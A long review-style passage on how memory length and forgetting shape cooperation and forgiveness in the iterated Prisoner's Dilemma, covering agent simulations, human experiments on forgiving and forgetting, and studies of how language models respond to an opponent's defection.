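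An earlier simulation, in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011), made the harsher assumption that agents remember a forgotten move as its opposite. At low error rates, grim trigger did best, but cooperation still fell sharply. According to the 2018 paper, defection dominated once the error rate passed 5 percent. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat agents that forget revert to a default behavior, and tit-for-tat stops being dominant as soon as recall is less than perfect.

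Concentrating an agent's contacts on a few partners reduced the damage from forgetting in the 2018 simulation. In the most uneven condition, which followed human contact patterns, an agent met its favorite partner 33 times and its two least frequent partners once each. It had only about two other interactions between meetings with its favorite, so at human forgetting rates it remembered the last meeting about 68 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent under equal contacts. This improved the cooperation rate by 7 percentage points at those forgetting rates for agents that guessed, and by as much as 53 points in some conditions for agents that fell back on older memories.

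### Tit-for-tat with a half-life

In *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity*, Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo (2018) built decay into the agent itself. Their agents wander at random, and any two that meet play one round. Half of the agents always defect. The others play a form of tit-for-tat and keep a list with an entry for every member of the group. An entry switches from "false" to "true" when that member defects, and the agent defects against anyone marked "true".

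The list can hold only *m* true entries, and when it is full the agent cannot record another defector. In every time step, each true entry has probability *p* of reverting to "false", which gives a half-life of ln 2/*p*, or about 23 steps if *p* is 0.03. The main results use a half-life of 800 steps. Memory also reduces an agent's payoff at every meeting, in proportion to the memory's capacity.

The best capacity grew with group size. A smaller list missed too many defectors, and a larger one carried too high a penalty. The time tit-for-tat needed to catch up with the defectors rose steeply with group size, and in groups of more than about 160 it never caught up.

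Hižak and colleagues suggest that decay can help by freeing space for new information. But in their model every agent marked "true" really is a permanent defector, so there are no mistaken quarrels for forgetting to end, and each forgotten entry gives a defector another chance to exploit the agent that forgot. The freed space matters only because the list has a limit, so an agent that could easily keep a complete log would not need it.

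Sharing memories had a much larger effect. In a second version, whenever two tit-for-tat agents met, they merged their lists, so each marked anyone whom either had marked. The tit-for-tat agents then caught up with the defectors up to four times faster in small groups and up to forty times faster in large ones. Merging works because the entries are accurate. If cooperators sometimes defected by accident, merging would spread each mistaken entry through the group.

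### Choosing whom to forget

Turker and Bingol (2021), in *Forgiveness is an Adaptation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, studied agents that have to decide which partner to forget when their memory is full. Each of their 126 agents cooperates with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, whoever its opponent is. An agent counts how often a partner has cooperated (*c*) and defected (*d*), and estimates the partner's reliability as

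(*c* + 1)/(*c* + *d* + 2).

If the result is 0.5 or less, the agent refuses to play. It always accepts strangers, including partners it has forgotten, so it treats them as if they intend to cooperate.

Turker and Bingol compared six rules for choosing which partner to forget when memory is full: a random partner, the most cooperative, the least cooperative, the least predictable, the one with the fewest games, or the one with the most. When all agents used the same rule and could remember less than about three quarters of the population, cooperators did worst by forgetting defectors and better by forgetting cooperators. When agents could remember more than 90 percent of the population, forgetting defectors worked better than forgetting cooperators. In mixed populations, where agents with all six rules competed, forgetting the worst defectors was the best rule at every memory size that required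 forgetting, and forgetting the best cooperators was the worst.

Forgetting defectors can help an agent because it gives reliable partners that happened to defect another chance. If a partner defects in the first game, the agent estimates its reliability at 1/3 and never plays it again unless the agent forgets it. Even a partner that cooperates in 95 percent of its games has a 5 percent chance of being rejected this way. For four of the six rules, cooperators that could remember everyone earned less than those that could remember 90 or 95 percent of the population.

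Turker and Bingol attribute the reversal between uniform and mixed populations to the competition, since a weak rule can look good when everyone else uses it too. The payoffs may also contribute. With the conventional values, an agent that plays a defector gets 0 points, no less than it would get by refusing, while the defector gets 5. In a mixed population, the forgetful agent alone gains from second chances, but the defectors' extra points lower everyone else's relative score. When all agents are forgetful, these losses add up.

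The result is weaker evidence for forgiveness than the title suggests. The agents do not reproduce, and their probabilities of cooperating never change, so no partner can learn to defect, wait until the agent has forgotten it, and defect again.

### Forgetting payoffs instead of acts

Two further models favor good memory, but of how much agents earned rather than what a partner did to them. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) let every agent see only its partner's last move, but varied which payoffs agents recalled when deciding whether to copy another agent's strategy. In one version, agents compared average payoffs over all their games, and in the other, they compared only the payoff from the last round.

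With the shorter payoff memory, cooperation fell from 52 to 37 percent when the benefit *b* was three times the cost *c*, and from 98 to 51 percent when it was ten times the cost. The agents also became less generous. If a lone defector plays a long game against agents that always answer cooperation with cooperation and forgive a defection with probability *q*, its last payoff is *b* with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, while the cooperators reliably get *b* − *c*. If agents compare only last payoffs, defection looks better whenever the defector was forgiven. The cooperators can resist it only if that happens less than half the time, so *q* has to stay below 1/2 however large the benefit is. If agents compare average payoffs, the limit is 1 − *c*/*b*, or 90 percent when the benefit is ten times the cost.

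Remembering one more payoff removes much of the problem. If the benefit is more than twice the cost, a defector that was forgiven once in two rounds averages *b*/2, which is less than *b* − *c*. A defector therefore has to be forgiven twice in a row to look successful, so the condition becomes *q*² < 1/2 and the limit on *q* rises to about 71 percent. In the simulations, a memory of two or three payoffs brought cooperation close to the level reached with perfect payoff memory.

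*Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future* (Danku, Perc and Szolnoki, 2019) models memory decay directly. Its agents cooperate or defect, and they change strategy by comparing payoffs rather than by reciprocating. A payoff from *m* rounds ago has the weight *α*ᵐ. In one comparison, mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator 1.3 and cooperating with a defector −0.1. The population ended in full defection with *α* = 0.5 and in full cooperation with *α* = 0.9. Since the model ignores weights below 1 percent, the agents looked back 6 rounds in the first case and 43 in the second.

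A defector at the edge of a group of cooperators earns a lot for a short time, until its neighbors defect too and it has nobody left to exploit. An agent that averages over a longer past gives less weight to this brief success, so defection spreads more slowly. In both models, better memory protects cooperation because agents can see that exploitation earns little over time. Neither model tests whether a long record of a partner's defections makes an agent unforgiving.

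### Where the explanation fails

Turker and Bingol's two experiments are the hardest to explain by the four differences. In both, agents forget the same kind of information, welcome strangers, meet unreliable partners and can refuse to play, yet the ranking of the rules reverses. The experiments differ only in the rules the other agents use. The four differences also leave out group size. When all ten of Stewart and Plotkin's agents played in a single game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained dominant.

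Long memories may be harmful in the model of Horváth and colleagues even without noise. Conditional cooperators in the model also meet real defectors and presumably defect against them. Neighbors who learn of this could mistake it for ordinary defection, a weakness that Hižak and colleagues describe in simple reputation scores. A longer memory would keep more of these justified defections on record, so the punishment trap could arise without any accident. However, this does not explain why the best memory length was 5 to 10 periods rather than 2 or 20.

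The evidence on partner choice is mixed as well. Being able to refuse a partner protected Turker and Bingol's agents from exploitation but also made them lose good partners. The agents of Stevens and colleagues could not choose their partners, but concentrated contacts still helped them because frequent contact kept their memories fresh.

Longer memory can reduce cooperation even when agents hold no grudges. *Effect of direct reciprocity and network structure on continuing prosperity* simulates a social networking service in which agents post articles and comment on those of others who reciprocate. Lengthening their memory from 1 to 20 rounds lowered cooperation on two types of network. An agent with one round of memory stops treating a neighbor as a reciprocator as soon as the neighbor fails to comment back. An agent with a longer memory keeps commenting for several rounds after the neighbor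 has stopped, because it still remembers the neighbor's earlier comments.

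## Human studies of memory, cooperation and forgiving

Programmers decide how a simulated agent responds to a longer memory. People bring their own rules to an experiment, so researchers can show them a longer record and see how they use it. Psychologists have also studied people who forgave, or refused to forgive, real wrongs against them, and what those people still remember. These findings bear on whether an agent that loses its record is doing anything like forgiving.

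### Showing people more of the past

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied how much of their past play with a partner students could see. The 368 university students in Beijing played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight, each round with a randomly chosen member of the group. They earned 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a defector earned 3 against a cooperator, who earned nothing. Partners were anonymous, but a screen showed students both players' moves from their last *L* meetings, where *L* was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for everyone in the group. Any two students met about once in seven rounds, so a history of two meetings usually went back about 14 rounds.

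Cooperation started near 50 percent in every condition and soon fell. It kept falling, to about 10 percent, among students who saw no history, but recovered and ended above 50 percent among those who saw any. In the second half of the game, cooperation was highest, at about 60 percent, among students who saw a history of two meetings. This was significantly higher than with no history or with four meetings, but not significantly higher than with one or three.

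Ma and colleagues controlled how much of an exact record each student could see. They describe this as an experiment on working memory, but they did not alter anyone's memory, so the experiment comes closer to testing a program with a history window than to testing a person who forgets.

Between 70 and 80 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who mostly cooperated if the partner had done so in at least half of the meetings on display. A longer window affected them in two opposing ways. They became less likely to betray a partner whose record was spotless, but a given share of defections put them off more. Ma and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula for the probability of cooperating:

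*P* = (*n*/*L*)^(*αL*) × (1 − *σ*^*L*)

Here *n* is the number of meetings in the window in which the partner cooperated. The first factor is the reaction to past defections, and the second is the chance of staying loyal to a partner with a clean record. With the fitted values, *α* = 0.0969 and *σ* = 0.3001, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Meetings shown | Clean record | One defection | Defections in half the meetings |
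|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | – |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Whether the longer window makes people less forgiving depends on the comparison. If a partner has defected in half the meetings shown, the probability of cooperation falls from 0.80 when people see two meetings to 0.76 when they see four. If the partner has defected once, the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.89, but the defection stays on the screen for four meetings instead of two.

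A student who defects once against a conditional cooperator, and cooperates at every other meeting, gains 1 point and then loses 2 points whenever the partner defects instead of cooperating. Under the formula, the expected total loss is 1.40 points with one meeting in view, 0.46 with two, 0.65 with three and 0.84 with four. The loss is smallest with two meetings in view, where cooperation peaked, and it exceeds the 1-point gain only with one. With any longer window, the punishment is too mild to deter a calculating partner, so a determined exploiter could have taken advantage of the students who cooperated most.

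This calculation depends on a formula with weak support. Ma and colleagues chose two numbers, *α* and *σ*, to make a population model match only four group-level cooperation rates. The model also predicts that half the population will be conditional cooperators, compared with 70 to 80 percent in the experiment. Ma and colleagues reply that these shares are hard to compare because real players may mix strategies.

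Other evidence from the experiment doesn't depend on the formula. Most pairs of students drifted into unbroken cooperation or unbroken defection and rarely left either state. When the screen showed only defections, students who saw one past meeting were more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two, three or four. This looks like a mild human version of the punishment trap in the simulations.

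The longest record in the experiment covered only four meetings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about logs of 50 or 500 rounds, although researchers who study language models have cited it when discussing such logs. With longer records, the downward trend beyond two meetings might continue, level off or reverse.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that human working memory may have stayed small because a larger one would have made cooperation harder. Their design can't test this because everyone in a group had the same memory window, whereas natural selection would depend on how a person with a longer memory fares among people with shorter ones.

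### Overloaded and faulty memories

Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave half of their participants a memory task to do between rounds. According to Stevens and colleagues' summary, participants without the extra task seemed to use a fairly complicated strategy based on the last two rounds. Those with the task used something closer to tit-for-tat, a simpler strategy but not an especially forgiving one.

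In the three experiments in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015), participants used their strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating what they held in mind, but not when it only required them to hold on to information. This fits the demands of the game, in which each new move by a partner replaces the previous one as the move to remember.

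Studies conflict on whether doing a second task reduces cooperation. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) found no effect. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), participants who classified tones while they played cooperated less. They also punished their partners less when the game gave them the chance, but their lower cooperation suggests that they were not simply being more forgiving. A second task takes up attention as well as memory, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of forgetting.

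People forget what their partners did even when remembering it is their only task. In the paper where they simulated agents that misremember moves as their opposite, Stevens and colleagues also tested 216 people. Participants saw photographs of simulated partners, each with a name and a move, such as "Ulrich cooperates". When a partner came up again, they earned 5 cents for correctly recalling his last move. They were wrong 9.5 percent of the time with five partners, 22.5 percent with ten and 24 percent with fifteen. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so participants with ten or more partners did about as well as if they had guessed on nearly half of the trials and remembered the rest.

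Interference from other partners caused most of the errors. The error rate was below 10 percent when the same partner came up twice in a row and doubled when even one other partner came in between. The number of earlier meetings with a partner made no difference. Participants invented ways to cope. One imagined the cooperators as members of a gang and tried to dislike the "traitors".

Memory errors were about equally common for cooperation (19.2 percent) and defection (18.8 percent). Such forgetting is noise and doesn't favor forgiveness, because a tit-for-tat player who misremembers moves this way will punish cooperative partners about as often as spare defectors.

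The error rates probably overstate the problem in everyday life, because the computer chose every move at random, so participants could not rely on a general impression that Ulrich was trustworthy, as people normally would. Such impressions also affect memory. In a 2016 experiment by Mieth and colleagues, people remembered cheating better when the cheater had looked trustworthy and the cheating came as a surprise. Stevens and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which players who recalled more biographical facts about their partners earned more when they met those partners in random order.

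### Does forgetting lead to forgiving?

Losing track of ten strangers in a game is very different from getting over a betrayal by a friend. When victims of a real wrong start to forget it, this might be a cause of their forgiving or a result of it. They might also stop minding while remembering the facts as well as ever.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of forgiveness. Decisional forgiveness is an intention to treat the offender well and not take revenge, which a person can form while still feeling resentment. Emotional forgiveness replaces resentment with warmer feelings, such as empathy. An artificial agent's forgiveness rate measures only its moves, so it is closer to decisional forgiveness.

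*Moving On or Deciding to Let Go* (Noreen and MacLeod, 2020) reports the most informative experiment on whether forgiving leads to forgetting or the reverse. It used real offenses and analyzed data from 360 people. In the first session, participants described a time when someone close had hurt them and they still felt some resentment. They also listed 20 words that described the offender, mostly unflattering, and 20 that did not. Between 7 and 11 days later, they reread their account and studied half of the words. Some then spent five minutes wishing the offender well, others resolved to treat the offender positively, and a third group received no instruction to forgive. The experimenters then told half of each group that the words had only been for practice and that they should forget them. All participants studied a second list, then tried to recall both lists and the offense.

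The table shows the share of the offender's words that each group recalled from the first list, and each group's average forgiveness rating in each session. A rating of 1 means complete forgiveness and 7 means none.

| Instruction about forgiving | Instruction about the words | Offender's words recalled | Forgiveness rating, first and second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remember | 59% | 4.72, 4.47 |
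| None | Forget | 54% | 4.37, 4.35 |
| Decide to forgive | Remember | 51% | 5.18, 4.60 |
| Decide to forgive | Forget | 54% | 5.13, 4.95 |
| Forgive emotionally | Remember | 45% | 5.02, 4.63 |
| Forgive emotionally | Forget | 24% | 5.02, 2.85 |

Only the last group became significantly more forgiving, and the change was large (*d* = 1.28, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations and 0.8 is conventionally considered large). Telling people to forget without asking them to forgive had almost no effect on forgiveness (*d* = 0.01).

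The people who received only the instruction to forget recalled 54 percent of the offender's words, not significantly fewer than the 59 percent recalled by the matching "remember" group. Because they hadn't forgotten, their ratings can't show whether forgetting causes forgiving.

*Forgiving you is hard, but forgetting seems easy* (Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod, 2014) reports an earlier experiment with a similar gap. Thirty students read about invented offenses, such as a professor wrongly accusing them of plagiarism, and decided which they would forgive. A week or two later, they learned to associate each offense with a cue word. They then saw some of the cues 16 times each while trying not to think of the offense. This impaired their memory only of offenses they had already decided to forgive. Suppressing an offense did not make the students more forgiving.

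Neither experiment tested whether making people forget a wrong they had not forgiven would lead them to forgive it. Noreen and MacLeod provide some evidence that forgetting can deepen forgiveness that has already begun. Among people who had wished the offender well, those told to forget the words scored nearly two points higher on forgiveness at the end than those told to remember them. Noreen and MacLeod propose a "virtuous circle", in which forgiving makes details easier to forget and forgetting them makes forgiving easier. Another explanation is that people who have just followed instructions to wish someone well and to forget that person's faults may realize what rating the researchers expect.

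### What forgiving does to memory

The evidence that forgiving makes forgetting easier is stronger. In the 2014 experiment, students remembered 61 percent of the forgiven offenses they had received no instruction about and 38 percent of those they had tried to suppress (*d* = 0.88). For unforgiven offenses, the figures were 63 and 62 percent. But the students had chosen which offenses to forgive, and they rated the unforgiven ones as more serious, with an average of 6.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the forgiven ones. Seriousness may therefore explain part of the difference.

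The figures of 61 and 63 percent show that forgiving reduced recall only when the students also tried to forget. Noreen and MacLeod found the same with real offenses when they asked participants to describe the original event again. Among people told to forget the words, 26.7 percent of those who had forgiven emotionally gave a complete description, compared with 45.0 percent of those who had decided to forgive and 51.7 percent of those who had received no instruction about forgiving. Among people told to remember the words, the three groups did not differ.

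A "complete" description had to match the first one on four points: what happened, what followed, how the offender tried to make amends and how the victim felt. Someone who matched only three counted as a failure, so the 26.7 percent figure does not mean that most emotional forgivers had forgotten what happened. On a looser test, which required only that the description be recognizably about the same event, forgiveness made no difference.

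In *Forgive and Forget*, Lichtenfeld, Buechner and colleagues (2015) found forgetting without any instruction to forget. They asked 42 women at a German university to imagine a fellow student who shirked group work or took credit for an idea. The women saw 20 words describing this person, ten of them relevant to the offense, such as "lazy" or "egoistic". They then spent 45 seconds on emotional forgiveness, decisional forgiveness or their own reactions. After two minutes of arithmetic, they had 30 seconds to write down as many of the words as they could.

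The emotional forgivers recalled 1.64 of the ten relevant words on average, against 2.53 for the decisional forgivers and 2.54 for the control group. The effect sizes are large (*d* of 1.05 and 0.94), but the difference is about one adjective per person, in groups of 13 to 15. The emotional forgivers also recalled slightly more of the irrelevant words, so the groups did not differ in overall recall. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that the bad character the victim attributed to the offender faded from memory, rather than the offense itself.

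The larger experiment by Noreen and MacLeod supports the same conclusion. Even when told to remember, people who forgave emotionally recalled 45 percent of the offender's words, compared with 59 percent for people who had no instruction to forgive. Emotional forgiveness seems to make the offender's faults come to mind less readily while leaving the victim able to recall the event itself, unless they work at forgetting it.

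### Fading feelings, lasting facts

Studies of wrongs that people have forgiven in their own lives support this picture. Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested two accounts in *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings*. The episodic fading account is that people remember forgiven wrongs less vividly and in less detail than unforgiven ones. The emotional fading account is that remembering forgiven wrongs feels less bad, though the memories need not be less detailed.

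Four studies with 1,479 people supported the second account. Participants rated their memories of forgiven wrongs as less negative and less intense, but no less detailed. In the last study, these differences in feeling were associated with less desire for revenge, less avoidance of the offender and more goodwill. Gabriela Fernández-Miranda summed up the result in PsyPost's *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories*: "we remember forgiven and not forgiven wrongs equally well".

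People forgive minor wrongs more readily than serious ones, which might explain the pattern without any effect of forgiveness. *Memories of forgiven wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026) therefore took into account how severe the wrong was and how close the victim had been to the offender. In its two studies, with 1,007 people, memories of forgiven wrongs were again less negative and less intense than memories of unforgiven ones, whatever the severity or closeness, but did not differ in detail.

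Participants in those two studies also remembered having felt just as bad at the time, whether or not they had since forgiven. Those who had forgiven did not remember the wrong as trivial, but thinking about it now was less painful.

These results are correlational, so they don't show whether the forgiving or the fading came first. A person may forgive because the feeling has already faded. The ratings also measure how detailed a memory seems to the person, not how accurate it is. Noreen and MacLeod could at least compare two descriptions of the same event. Still, if forgiving usually erased much of the memory, some sign of it should have appeared in studies with almost 2,500 people in total.

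Wu, Broom and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of forgiveness in the laboratory in *Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative*. Participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures, most of them unpleasant, that they believed two other people had chosen for them. One of the two then apologized, explaining that a boss had unfairly blamed them for a mistake that day, and the other gave a casual, indifferent answer. Participants saw the unpleasant pictures again, with instructions to forgive the first person and simply look at the second person's choices. They rated the pictures again the next day.

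Forgiving made the pictures seem less unpleasant. Some of this improvement wore off overnight, but the ratings were still better than at the start and had improved more than those for the other person's pictures. The researchers also compared patterns of activity in two brain regions, one associated with thinking about other people's minds and one with memory for events. When a picture had become less upsetting by the second day, activity in these regions more closely resembled the activity during forgiveness. Wu and colleagues conclude that people "forgive and update", meaning that they add what they have learned about the offender to the memory and keep the rest.

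The sample was small, since only 23 of the 43 people recruited both completed the experiment and believed the cover story. A more serious weakness is that participants always tried to forgive the person who had apologized, so the apology alone might have improved the ratings.

### How forgiveness grows with time

Time helps people forgive, but at a diminishing rate. In *On the Form and Function of Forgiving*, McCullough, Luna and colleagues (2010) compared several mathematical curves for the growth of forgiveness after an offense. A logarithmic curve fitted best in their two studies, ahead of linear, exponential, power and hyperbolic curves. In its simplest form, forgiveness after time *t* is

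*F*(*t*) = *a* + *b* ln *t*,

where *a* is the starting level and *b* the speed of growth. Multiplying the time by ten always adds the same amount, so a victim becomes as much more forgiving between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. The next equal step takes until day 1,000.

Artificial agents often discount old defections on a different schedule from people. If an agent multiplies the weight of a defection by 0.9 every round, the weight halves about every six and a half rounds, however old the defection is. Under the logarithmic curve, each equal gain in forgiveness takes ten times as long as the one before. A constant decay rate that matched a person's first few days of forgiving would therefore be much too fast for the following months.

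The curve also casts doubt on Noreen and MacLeod's explanation for one of their findings. Participants in all their groups rated the offense as less serious in the second session than in the first, with ratings falling from 5.8 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Noreen and MacLeod connect this drop with the passage of time, but the offenses were almost 13 years old on average and the sessions were only about nine days apart. For an offense that old, nine more days should add less than a thousandth of the forgiveness gained between day 1 and day 10. The drop more likely came from writing about the offense and then rereading the account.

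### A human model for artificial agents

Most people who forgive an offence still remember it, but it affects them less. For agent B, the nearest equivalent would be to keep A's round 51 defection in the log but give it less weight when choosing a move. Deleting the entry would go further than human forgiveness normally does, since even the people whom Noreen and MacLeod asked to both forgive and forget could still say what had happened to them.

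Some philosophers go further and treat memory as a condition of forgiveness. Crystal L'Hote argues that a person forgives only if an explicit memory of the wrong plays a part in the change of attitude. By this standard, an agent whose history window has moved past a defection has not forgiven it, even if it starts cooperating again. *Unpleasant Memories on the Web in Employment Relations* cites the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who compares forgiving to dealing with an unsatisfactory passage in a piece of writing. The writer can delete the passage or cross it out, and a crossed-out passage stays legible, so the writer can still learn from the mistake.

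The human studies show only which design resembles forgiveness more closely, not whether it would earn an agent more points or protect it from exploitation. One practical advantage of fading an entry instead of deleting it is that the agent can restore its full weight if the partner defects again.

Discounting every old defection at the same rate would still leave out much of how people forgive. The students in the 2014 experiment mainly forgave the less serious offenses, and the participants in the brain-scanning study had heard an apology and a reason. An agent that forgave as these people did would discount A's defection quickly after learning that a fault had caused it, and would discount a deliberate defection of the same age slowly or not at all. It would need to store more than the list of moves that most of the experiments with artificial agents provide.

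## How language models respond to defection when they see the full record

Some language models stop cooperating for good after a single defection. Others return to cooperation within a round or two, although the defection is still in their prompt, so a complete record isn't enough to make a model unforgiving. GPT-4o responds to defection as grim trigger would even when its prompt describes only one past round, which shows that a model can also be unforgiving without a complete record. Forgiveness varies much more clearly with the model, the wording of the prompt and the opponent than with how much of the record the model sees.

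### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Much of the evidence that language models can be unforgiving comes from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves and payoffs. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

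GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every later round. It never defected against a program that always cooperated, so it was responding to its opponent's early defection. Against the same opponent, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, defected only once, as tit-for-tat would. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against any opponent. Claude 2 defected in eight of the ten rounds, but it defected in nine against the program that always cooperated, so its defections were not retaliation.

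GPT-4's response also earned it more points than text-davinci-003, 90 compared with 74, because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 was told in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Its apparent refusal to forgive may therefore have been, at least in part, exploitation of a partner that would not retaliate. The game also had a known ending, which already favors defection.

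Akata and colleagues varied the prompt by reordering and renaming the options, giving payoffs in points, dollars or coins, adding cover stories and explicit goals, and lengthening the game. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two versions, both with payoffs in coins. It started cooperating again when the prompt pointed out that the other player can make mistakes, which gave it a reason to treat the defection as an accident even though the log was unchanged.

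*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people play against a chatbot. Its review of earlier work still describes GPT-4 as unforgiving, and reports that other language models mostly cooperate unconditionally or play tit-for-tat.

### Differences between models

Newer models differ at least as much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the full history in the prompt. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8 percent. Cooperation could also change sharply from one of a company's models to the next. The rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated almost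 seven times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A low cooperation rate doesn't always mean a low forgiveness rate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time even in the first round, when it had nothing to forgive. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always began by cooperating. In one response that Affonso reproduces, it cooperated in round 7 even though its partner had defected in rounds 5 and 6, citing the long-run benefit to both players. All 25 models saw complete records, so having them cannot explain the differences between models, though it may still raise or lower each model's rate.

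Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured forgiveness more directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They told each model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first three columns of figures show how often each model cooperated. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how long two copies of a model would take to return to mutual cooperation after one accidental defection, if no other move went wrong.

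| Model | After the partner alone defected | After the model alone defected | After both defected | Average time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never; they take turns defecting |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 9.5 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never; both keep defecting |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 3.2 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 3.9 rounds |

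The entries of 0 and 100 percent for GPT-5 follow from the researchers' description of its strategy as a mixture of Pavlov and Forgiver. Four of the five models never cooperated right after a partner had exploited them, but the resulting defection lasts anywhere from three rounds to forever. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 keep taking turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat agents do. Two copies of GPT-5 escape this pattern because GPT-5 sometimes defects twice in a row, so both copies defect in the same round and then both cooperate. Only Llama 3.3 sometimes forgave an unprovoked defection immediately. It did so 26 percent of the time, which is low enough to deter deliberate defection under these payoffs, where the limit is one third.

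In experiments by Pal and colleagues, GPT-4o played grim trigger when it saw only the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 was harsher when it saw two rounds than when it saw one, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. The researchers also ran ten-round games with the full history in the prompt, but no model defected before the last round, so no model had a chance to forgive a defection.

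### The wording of the prompt

In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues told the models that the interaction would last "several rounds". When they instead gave a probability that it would end after each round, Llama 3.3 switched to grim trigger, even when that probability was 1 percent and the game was therefore likely to be long. Its forgiveness rate after a partner's defection fell from 26 percent to zero.

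Stating a goal had a larger effect. The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost unconditionally. Under the same instruction, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger and GPT-5 played a version of Pavlov. Many studies, including the one by Fontana and colleagues, give models a goal of this kind, so part of the harshness they measure may come from the instruction.

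Instructions also matter when a model writes a strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the neutral strategies Claude 4.6 wrote always cooperated with each other when there was no noise, and its aggressive ones never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction to be aggressive less strictly, and its aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41 percent of the time.

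A model can also become more forgiving when players can talk. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studied games in which moves sometimes went wrong. Agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 percent of the time when they could not communicate and 22 percent when they could exchange messages. The paper's explanation is that messages reveal what a partner intends to do next, which helps an agent tell an accident from exploitation. This would also explain why GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues mentioned mistakes.

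### The opponents

Forgiveness rates from actual games also depend on who else is playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player. The prompt listed up to 20 past moves, which was usually the entire record because most matches ended sooner. The table shows how often the language models cooperated in three tournaments, in which each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round. In the third, the only opponents were language models, a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a random player.

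| Model | Opponents | After the partner alone defected | After the model alone defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mixed | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mixed, with random players re-added | 23% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed, with random players re-added | 11% | 19% | 7% |
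| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 63% | 65% | 40% |

GPT-4o mini forgave a partner's defection three times as often among other language models as it did in the mixed tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models adapt to their surroundings. Some of the change could also come from the situations the models faced, since a model that meets many partners that keep defecting will have a low average forgiveness rate even if it always responds to the same history in the same way.

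Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was forgiving enough to be exploitable. At its measured rates, a partner that defected once and then went back to cooperating would gain 2 points and lose about 1.7 to retaliation. It still grew from four copies to five in the tournament, while GPT-4o mini shrank from four to three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least forgiving of the three, grew to six.

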